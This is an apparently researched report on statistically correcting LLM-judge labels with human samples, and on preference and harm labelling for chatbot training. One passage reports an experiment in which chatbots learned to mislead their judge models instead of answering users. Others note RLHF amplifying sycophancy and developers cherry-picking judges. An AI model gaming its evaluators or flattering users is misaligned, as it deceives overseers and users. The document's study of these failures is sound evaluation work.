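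The rate of wrong conclusions was about 31 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Random labels had a rate of 53 per cent, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing. The rate also varied by task, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models on political ideology. One task led to wrong conclusions half the time despite an F1 score of 93 per cent, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions either.

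Part of the 31 per cent comes from the sharp cutoff for significance. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the machine labels give 0.051, the study counts a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates are almost the same. The false positive rate rose to nearly 70 per cent when the human p-value was just above 0.05. But errors were also common far from the cutoff. Even when the machine labels gave the right significance result and direction, the estimated effect size was off by at least 40 per cent on average.

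Two features of the study limit how far its figures apply to current alignment work. The models all date from 2025 or earlier (the best known is GPT-4o), and stronger ones should make fewer errors. The team also removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, so the figures describe relatively clear texts.

Removing those items also weakens the study's finding that human agreement on a task didn't predict the rate of wrong conclusions. Most tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of exactly 1 after the removal, which left little variation to test. It is still sensible not to treat high human agreement as proof that a model will do well.

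Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors they measured explained only 15 per cent of the variation, and prompt choices accounted for under 1 per cent of the explained variation. Wording could still matter, because the prompt measures recorded only how detailed the prompt was and whether it included worked examples. The team tried every model with five to seven prompts per task. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent.

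A developer who tries several judges and prompts, then reports the one that makes its chatbot look safest, could mislead readers without changing any labels by hand. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

The developer can measure a judge's errors by having people label a random sample of the same items. Suppose a judge model flags 800 of 10,000 agent transcripts, or 8 per cent, for actions beyond what the user authorised. People then label 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 40 of the 500, and the people flag 28. The judge's rate is too high by 12 in 500, or 2.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5.6 per cent.

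This method is called prediction-powered inference. In the form that Dorner and colleagues use, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a machine label and $y$ a human one, with 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The first average covers the $N$ = 9,500 transcripts that only the judge labelled. The second covers the $n$ = 500 that both labelled. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right.

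The judge's uncorrected figure looks more precise than it is. With 10,000 labels, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. That interval accounts for random variation in which transcripts the developer collected, but not for the judge's mistakes.

After correction, the uncertainty depends mainly on how often the judge and the people differ:

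$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}-y)}{n}$$

Errors that cancel out in the average still add to the second term. The judge could have reached 40 flags in the sample with 20 false flags and 8 missed transcripts, or with 14 false and 2 missed. The estimate is 5.6 per cent either way, but its standard error is not the same:

| Judge's errors in the 500 transcripts | Human labels alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
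|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false flags, 8 missed | 1.03 points | 1.09 points | 0.86 points |
| 14 false flags, 2 missed | 1.03 points | 0.84 points | 0.69 points |

With the less accurate judge, the plain correction is slightly worse than discarding all 10,000 machine labels and using only the 500 human ones, which also give 5.6 per cent (28 of 500). Machine labels can add precision by showing whether the random sample happened to contain a higher share of suspicious transcripts than the rest, but a judge that makes many errors shows this less reliably.

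The weighted correction avoids the loss by mixing the two estimates:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\hat\theta_{\text{human}}$$

This $\lambda$ is a weight, unrelated to the bias in the regression formula. Its best value is higher for a more accurate judge, about 0.46 in the first row and 0.61 in the second. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. The developer has to estimate the weight from the same sample, so a very small sample may not give the full benefit.

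The same approach works for comparisons. Ludwig and colleagues run the regression on the machine labels, run it again on the model's errors in the human-labelled sample, and subtract the second result from the first. They tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained annotators had sorted by topic. In each of 1,000 repetitions they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

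Another approach uses the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the first row of the table, the judge flags 20 of the 28 transcripts that people flag (71.4 per cent) and 20 of the other 472 (4.2 per cent). In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.080-0.042}{0.714-0.042} \approx 0.056$$

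which is the same answer as before. The danger is in reusing the rates for a different agent. Suppose a new agent's misconduct is subtler, so the judge catches only half of it. If the true rate is 8 per cent, the judge will flag about 7.9 per cent of transcripts, and the old error rates will turn this into 5.4 per cent. A developer needs a new human sample for each system it compares, or at least evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

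### Design-based supervised learning

A simple random sample works badly when misconduct is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 shows it, a random sample of 500 will contain no examples about 95 per cent of the time. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people label some kinds of item more often than others, as long as the developer knows each item's chance of selection and that chance is above zero.

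DSL replaces each label with an adjusted value. In the notation of Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, slightly simplified, it is

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and anything else known about the item. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ is the chance that the item was selected for human labelling, and $Y_i$ is the human label. The prediction comes from a model fitted to other human-labelled items, so an item's own label is never used to predict it. The developer can then average the adjusted values or use them as the outcome in a regression.

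Individual adjusted values look strange. In the first row of the table, people confirmed half of the judge's flags, so the prediction for a flagged transcript is 0.5. Each transcript had a 1 in 20 chance of being checked by a person. A flagged transcript that nobody checked keeps 0.5. One that a person confirmed gets 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5, and one that a person rejected gets −9.5. The average over all 10,000 transcripts is 0.056.

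These methods correct the average but leave the individual labels unchanged. The developer learns that about 400 of the 800 flags are false and that the judge missed about 160 transcripts, but doesn't learn which ones, apart from those people checked. A filter that acts on each flag will make the same mistakes, and a reward model trained on the labels will still learn from the errors.

Choosing the sample well can improve precision without more labelling. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about 40 that the less accurate judge had flagged. If people instead labelled 125 flagged transcripts and 375 unflagged ones, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points. Labelling only flagged transcripts would be a mistake, because the developer would learn nothing about the misconduct the judge had missed.

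DSL assumes that the human labels are correct. Chew and Williams extend it to projects in which ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert labels only some of the items. Their method uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine labels. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error of the estimate by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information.

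The expert can review disagreements more often than agreements, but must review some of both. Many projects send only disputed items to an expert, but the method would fail if they did so here, because nobody would catch the mistakes that both annotators made. Chew and Williams define the right label as the one the expert procedure would assign, so if that procedure measures the wrong concept, the corrected results will too.

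### How many human labels are worth having

Researchers disagree about whether machine labels are worth keeping once people have labelled a sample. Ludwig and colleagues argue that the labels let researchers get more accurate estimates from a small human sample. In their tests on bills, machine-label estimates corrected with the human sample had a lower average error than the human sample alone in every combination of topic, model and prompt. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) argues that researchers always need a human sample, whose size limits the precision of the result, and that this "calls into question the very relevance of the LLMs themselves".

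Baumann and colleagues found evidence for the sceptical view. They compared several ways of using a human sample:

- With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10 per cent.
- Adding machine labels without correcting them raised it to between 30 and 38 per cent.
- DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought it much closer to the intended 5 per cent. But they missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.
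- With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent, better on average than any method that used a model.

Uncorrected labels make an estimate look more certain than it is, so they produce more statistically significant results, both true and false. A corrected estimate has a wider interval, so a small but real difference may not reach significance. Missing such differences isn't evidence that the corrections are faulty.

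The comparison with human labels alone is harder to reconcile with Ludwig and colleagues' results. Sample sizes may explain part of the conflict. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the human sample could make up as much as 70 per cent of a dataset, which left few other texts where machine labels could add information. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests on bills, it was 5 per cent. Baumann and colleagues also counted verdicts on significance, while Ludwig and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the truth. A developer with a million transcripts and 500 human labels is closer to the situation Ludwig and colleagues studied.

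Dorner and colleagues prove that even then, if the judge is no more accurate than the system under test, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed, however many machine labels the developer adds. In a safety test, the system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are acceptable, which is 94.4 per cent in the worked case. The judge with 28 errors is also right on 94.4 per cent of the transcripts, so the limit applies to it. With the weighted correction, the 500 human labels give the same precision as about 720 would alone. The judge with 16 errors is right on 96.8 per cent, so the limit doesn't apply, and the 500 labels give the same precision as about 1,110.

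This limit is hard to overcome when misconduct is rare. If 1 per cent of transcripts show it, a judge must label more than 99 per cent of all transcripts correctly for the savings to exceed a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues' experiments produced larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones, but developers usually most want help evaluating a new model that may be better than any available judge.

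Advice on how many texts humans should label varies widely. Ludwig and colleagues saw substantial benefits with 125 to 250 human labels. Yang advises 600 to 1,000 or more, because corrected estimates from smaller samples had large standard errors. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5 to 10 per cent of the texts. A percentage is a poor guide, because precision depends mostly on the number of human labels. Labelling 5 per cent of the transcripts gives only 100 labels in a dataset of 2,000, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million.

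It is better to base the sample size on the precision that the decision requires. The 500 human labels in the worked case give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 7.6 per cent. That may be enough to show that the misconduct rate is below 10 per cent, but not that it is below 6 per cent. Comparisons need many more labels. If the developer splits the 500 equally between two agents with similar rates, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, twice that of the single rate. Reducing it to 1.0 would take about 2,000 labels in total.

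### Ambiguity-aware bounds

All these corrections assume that each item has one right label. Some transcripts have more than one defensible label, for example when a user's instructions could reasonably mean either that the agent may delete old files or that it may only list them. If people must pick one verdict, the human rate of 5.6 per cent depends partly on how they resolve such cases.

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. Let $A_i$ be 1 if more than one label for item $i$ is defensible and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be the label the item received. The true rate then lies between

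$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big]$$

Counting every ambiguous item as a "no" gives the lower bound, and counting every one as a "yes" gives the upper bound. Suppose people decide that 15 of the 500 transcripts are ambiguous and that 22 of the other 485 clearly show misconduct. The bounds are then 22/500 and 37/500, or 4.4 and 7.4 per cent. The earlier figure of 5.6 per cent came from counting six of the 15 ambiguous transcripts as misconduct.

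People can't check every transcript for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a proxy and correct it in the same way as DSL corrects labels. The correction matters because models sometimes agree on texts that divide people. If the models disagree on 4 per cent of all transcripts, and people check 500 of them, the two measures can be compared on those 500. If the models disagree on 20 (4 per cent) and people find 15 ambiguous (3 per cent), the proxy is 1 percentage point too high, and the corrected estimate for all transcripts is 4 − 1 = 3 per cent.

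The developer can use the bounds to check whether a conclusion depends on disputed cases. If another agent's bounds are 8 to 10 per cent, it has a higher rate of misconduct than the first agent however the developer resolves the ambiguous transcripts. If they are 6 to 9 per cent, which agent has the higher rate may depend on how the developer reads the unclear instructions, and more labels under the same codebook won't settle it.

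The basic version assumes that the labels on clear items are correct, although Nakamura and colleagues also offer a version that relaxes this assumption. The bounds are estimates too, so a developer should report a confidence interval around each. The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues still advise marking items as ambiguous liberally, because missing an ambiguous item can make the range too narrow to contain every defensible answer, while marking a clear one as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary. If 40 per cent of items are ambiguous, the range will be 40 percentage points wide, and the developer would do better to rewrite the codebook.

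## Preference labels

People who compare the same two chatbot answers often choose differently. Omar and colleagues measured agreement among people on 300 items from MultiPref, a preference dataset, and found an alpha of 0.28. If both answers were equally likely to be chosen, this alpha would mean that two people agree on about 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People agreed even less about generated images, videos and speech.

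| Dataset | What people compared | Alpha among people | Highest alpha with a model in one person's place | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Chatbot answers | 0.28 | 0.33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.12 (Llama 3.1-8B) |
| T2I-DPO | Images | 0.12 | 0.15 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.00 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
| Vibe-Arena | Images | 0.12 | 0.14 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | −0.05 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
| T2V-Preference | Videos | 0.04 | 0.08 (two Gemini models) | −0.01 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
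| TTS-Preference | Speech | 0.01 | 0.02 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.12 (Qwen2-Audio-7B) |

The gap between the models is larger than the gap between these figures, because each mixed panel still contains two people. On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with a typical person works out to about 0.36, and Llama 3.1-8B's to about 0.04. Gemini therefore predicts a person's choice more reliably than another person does. In the other four datasets, alpha among the human annotators is below the minimum of 0.2 set by Omar and colleagues, so matching those annotators means little.

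Some of this disagreement arises because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. People who picked their favoured answer 80 per cent of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at that rate. Participants repeated 74 per cent of choices they had first marked "much better", but only 59 per cent of those marked "slightly better". A developer who records the strength of each preference can therefore tell which labels are likely to be stable.

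Agreement also depends on the subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Any two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent. A model that always gave the majority verdict would therefore match a randomly chosen expert about 86 per cent of the time, so the real limit for a model trained on these labels is higher than the 71.4 per cent that the paper treats as a practical upper limit.

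### People, models and both together

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI compared several ways of labelling the same pairs by counting how often each method matched their reference labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People and models | 87% | 77% |
| People and models, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

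Human annotators chose the reference labels with help from models and a search engine. Models first wrote a description of each pair, which included the qualities a user would want and a short guideline for choosing between the answers. Annotators checked and edited these descriptions. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could consult leading models but had to make the final decision themselves. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

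This reference favours the combined methods because they resemble the procedure that produced it. The people working alone had no models to help them check facts, which partly explains their 81 per cent. The retrieved examples also came from the reference set itself, so the last row partly measures how well the method copies the same team's earlier decisions. The gap between models alone and people alone is harder to attribute to these biases, and it is about twice as large on subjective pairs (13 points) as on objective ones (6 points). On subjective pairs, adding models to people gained only one point without retrieved examples to guide them.

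The Skywork team also tested how the labels affected reward models. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. Adding the written descriptions raised it by 1.1, and the full procedure with tools raised it by 3.2. In a separate test, filtering the data with models alone added 0.1. Ordinary human labelling was therefore barely better than machine labelling, and most of the benefit came from the guidelines and tools.

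Over eight rounds of labelling, the full method reached a score of 83.0, and a version without human guidance reached about 74.5. Current models might narrow this gap, because many of the project's judge models date from 2024 and 2025 and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale.

### Dividing the work between people and models

According to Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and a machine label costs less than a cent. At those prices, labelling 100,000 pairs by hand would cost at least $100,000. Sending a fifth of them to people and the rest to a model would cost about $21,000.

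Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, developed a method for choosing which pairs people should label:

1. Collect both a human and a machine label for every pair in a dataset. They created MultiPref for this purpose.
2. Build many mixtures of the two kinds of label, train a reward model on each, and record its benchmark score.
3. Fit another model that predicts this score from the kinds of pair that people labelled, such as how complex the prompts were.
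4. For a new dataset, find the mixture with the highest predicted score and send those pairs to people.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and machine labels scored 7 to 13 per cent higher on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, than those trained on all-human or all-machine labels. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, benefited most from human labels. But RewardBench is an imperfect target. When the Skywork team compared 31 open reward models, those scoring above 90 on it were not consistently better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

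A method that maximises one overall score may also collect few labels from people whose preferences the model predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues address this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026). They use a small model to predict each person's choices from a profile, then estimate where it is wrong by comparing its predictions with those of three larger models. If the small model gives a 90 per cent chance that someone prefers answer A, and the larger models also average 90 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.09. If the larger models average 40 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.49, so a human label is much more useful.

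The method then weighs that gain by who receives it. The value of asking one person about one pair is approximately

$$\frac{s}{M}\; w\; (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $s$ is the expected error, $M$ is the number of pairs per person, and $w$ is larger for people in a group the developer has chosen to prioritise. $U$ measures how accurately the labels so far represent this person, with 1 as perfect. The setting $\rho$ controls how strongly the method favours people whom the labels represent badly. At $\rho = -5$, a label for someone with $U = 0.7$ counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative label for someone with $U = 0.9$. The method picks the most valuable question, updates $U$ for that person and repeats until the budget runs out.

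Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted people's preferences. Those trained only on machine labels did worst, and those trained only on correct labels did best. Replacing 20 per cent of the machine labels closed 75 to 86 per cent of that gap. But the preferences in these training tests were synthetic, so no real person supplied the "human" labels. The machine labels came from a model with 4 billion parameters, which probably left more errors to fix than a leading model would. The method also looks for errors where the models differ, so it can overlook a person whom they all misread in the same way.

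### How training turns a small bias into a habit

Lambert's rule of thumb is that machine preference labels are "low-noise and high-bias" compared with human ones. Consistent bias usually harms training more than random noise does.

As in the antidepressant example, a reward model with enough data can learn the right order even if many annotators choose at random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. With half random, it still scored 0.757. It fell to 0.532, near the chance level of 0.5, only when every label was random.

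Suppose instead that a judge model makes no random errors but has a slight bias towards bulleted lists, choosing the answer with a list in 53 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a shift of this size to show how a reward model learns a bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 53 per cent corresponds to a reward lead of $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12 points, for the answer with the list. More labels from the same judge make the estimate of this lead more precise but do not reduce the lead.

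Training then magnifies the lead. For the training objective given at the start, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from the original model, the best possible model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of using a list by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3. A chatbot that originally used lists in half its answers would use them in 77 per cent, or in 92 per cent with $\tau = 0.05$. In an evaluation, the same judge would have been off by three percentage points.

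Human labels can cause the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if annotators favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken view, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and optimisation can then strengthen that tendency.

Adding a few human labels to the pile does little about such a bias. If a developer mixes 1,000 unbiased human labels with 99,000 from the judge, lists still win 52.97 per cent of equal pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Their version of direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

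$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{machine}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{human}} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the machine label and $z$ is the human label. The first term is the average loss on the $N$ machine-labelled pairs. The second uses $n$ pairs that have both labels to estimate how far the judge's errors distort that average. This method applies the idea of correcting an average with a random sample to the training loss. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model than the rest.

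Xia and colleagues report that, in tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, this brought models close to ones trained entirely on human labels. Like the earlier corrections, this one works only if the human labels are right.

### Biases in current judge models

Position bias is the easiest bias to deal with. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on pairs shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. The gap from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69 per cent of the time. Reasoning and frontier models had less position bias, although only one of three newer reasoning judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a gap below 0.05. A model's family is a poor guide to its position bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.125.

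A chatbot in training can't exploit the labeler's position bias as long as the developer shuffles the order of the answers. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, so it can't learn from position, and the bias acts like random noise. The bias becomes a consistent error if the dataset always lists one model's answers first.

Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't correct a bias toward longer ones, because length is a property of the answer itself. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compared how often judges and human annotators chose the longer answer. GPT-4o mini chose it more often than the humans did by 11.3 percentage points and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9, while two small models chose it less often by about 2. When the annotators considered two answers equally good but the judge preferred one, it chose the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time. That rate corresponds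 to a lead of 0.79 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, more than six times the lead in the example about lists.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in a Skywork judge but clear length bias in the three others it examined. It warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy against human preferences can obscure what each judge favours. A developer can check for such biases by having people mark pairs of answers they consider equally good, then looking at which answers the judge picks.

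Researchers disagree about whether judges favour their own answers, partly because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten recent models score their own and others' answers. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher, while one Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends a stricter test that compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a similarly capable model's wrong answer.

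*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers. The judges ranked their own answers between 0.32 and 2.94 places higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and better models didn't consistently show a larger effect.

This measure can't distinguish favouritism from shared mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may say so in an answer and then approve that answer as a judge. The distinction matters little for training, because the reward model learns the mistake either way. Using a judge from another developer may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. Human labels on the same answers are a better check.

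### Comparing the trained models

A judge's agreement with its reference labels only indirectly measures how its labels will affect training. Google's 2023 study compared the finished models directly. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the model trained on machine labels won 50 to 53 per cent of the time against the one trained on human labels. Those tests covered summaries and helpful dialogue, and used much weaker models than today's.

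Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a more controlled experiment. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. Training greatly reduced the difference in how closely the two kinds agreed with the large model. The team then used each judge to train chatbots and had the large model score the chatbots.

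Chatbots trained with the direct judges earned rising scores from their own judge, but their scores from the large model eventually fell because they had learned to exploit their own judge's weaknesses. Chatbots trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the large model, but the researchers read the outputs and found that these chatbots had learned to mislead judge models instead of answering the user. A small Llama model trained this way won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

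The experiment shows that chatbots can turn out very different despite similar agreement scores, and that a second judge model may not detect the problem. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training, because it had no human labels and by default the team left out the penalty for moving away from the original model.

A Llama model trained with the best new Skywork reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the best earlier Skywork reward model. But those benchmarks rely on judge models, and the new reward model also had far more training data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from human guidance. Before adopting machine labels, a developer should train two small models, one on each kind of label, and have people compare their answers without knowing which model wrote which.

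### Choosing labels by type of pair

**Checkable pairs.** Some pairs have an answer that a person or program could verify, such as whether code runs or a drug dose is correct. Machine labels are the better choice for these pairs if the model actually does the check. The Skywork team found models with tools more efficient and reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code. Its combined panel of judge models chose the correct answer in 89.6 per cent of pairs on a test with verifiable answers, but matched the choices of users on the voting site Chatbot Arena in only 75.7 per cent. People with the relevant expertise should still check a random sample.

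In **rule-governed pairs**, the developer's written policy determines which answer is better. For example, it may require any answer about stopping an antidepressant to warn against stopping suddenly. A model can label these pairs if its labels match the policy designers' own on new cases. Adding similar cases that have already been labeled to the prompt should help, as it did for the Skywork team. If both answers follow the policy equally well, the label should be a tie, because forcing a choice would let the judge's bias toward length or lists determine the label.

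Machine labels have the weakest support on matters of taste or values. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pieces of writing, and agreement between them was very low (alpha = 0.07). One annotator favoured the reasoning models on 70 to 80 per cent of pairs for most qualities, while another preferred their writing overall only 37 per cent of the time. This seemed to reflect differences in which qualities they valued, not just carelessness. Judge models also do worse on disputed answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between judges' scores and average human scores was 0.31 across all answers, but as low as 0.10 for the answers people disagreed about most.

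For pairs on which people disagree, the developer needs several labels from the people whose preferences the chatbot should serve, and should record how those labels split instead of just the majority's choice. A model can fill in the remaining labels only if it predicts each group's choices well.

Models can also sort the pairs into objective and subjective, but their classifications need checking. Human reviewers agreed with 87.4 per cent of a sample of 500 pairs classified by the Skywork team's models. Sending a checkable pair to people by mistake wastes about a dollar, but treating a matter of taste as checkable adds the judge's own preference to the training data as if it were fact.

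## Harm labels

The question "Is this harmful?" can mean either "Does this text break a written policy?" or "Would people find this text harmful?" For example, a policy may allow a chatbot to repeat a slur to explain its history, even though some readers would find the reply harmful. Labeling policy violations resembles content analysis with a codebook, because the developer can point to a rule that settles the case. Labels for whether people would find a text harmful depend on whom the developer asks.

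### Breaking a policy and being seen as harmful

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these two kinds of labelling prescriptive and descriptive. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the instructions differed between groups. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

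| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement. The first two groups also disagreed about largely the same posts, which suggests that people with only a short definition relied on their own views. A developer who gives annotators or a judge model one sentence about harm is therefore probably not measuring compliance with a policy. Real policies can be very long. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues cite.

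Low agreement on policy labels suggests that the annotators misapplied the rules or that the rules have gaps. On perceived harm, it may just show that opinions differ, so rewriting the instructions until everyone agrees would erase the differences the labels are meant to record.

Even detailed policies can be ambiguous or misapplied. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks the rule. Some annotators also judge the user's request along with the chatbot's reply, even when the instructions mention only the reply.

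Oesterling and colleagues try to find such differences from the labels alone. They built a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used a model to mark which ones appear in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels that treats a text as safe unless the text contains concepts, or combinations of concepts, that the annotator tends to label unsafe. These simple models predicted the labels of judge models with more than 80 per cent accuracy. A developer could fit one to a judge model's labels and another to the policy team's, and look for concepts that only the judge treats as unsafe. Someone still has to read examples to find out why the two differ, because the list doesn't capture how a text uses the concepts it mentions.

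### Who finds a conversation unsafe

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built DICES, the best-known dataset on perceived harm in chatbot conversations, to show how safety judgments vary between people (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). They started with conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of the dataset, DICES-350, they recruited 123 raters in the United States from a range of age and ethnic groups. Every rater judged the last reply in each of the same 350 conversations.

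The raters answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60 per cent were safe, 33 per cent were unsafe and 6 per cent were unsure.

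A single "yes" is enough to rate a conversation unsafe, so the overall rating is sensitive to mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 1 per cent of questions, at random, would rate about 15 per cent of entirely safe conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in the overall ratings may come from this rule rather than from differing views.

Trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34 per cent of them. The experts were usually stricter. They called 30 per cent of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4 per cent. A judge model that always matched the experts would therefore match the majority on only 66 per cent of conversations. Part of the gap comes from using a majority vote, which counts a conversation as safe even if 45 per cent of raters call it unsafe. The experts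 also write the guidelines for raters, so they may notice breaches that other people overlook. Their labels are the better reference for enforcing a policy, but the raters' labels are more useful for predicting how the public would react.

Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test on DICES-350, where human alpha is 0.20, the lowest level at which they recommend using the test. Four models passed with pooled labels, but only Gemma 3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. It is also the only one of the four that anyone can download. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups.

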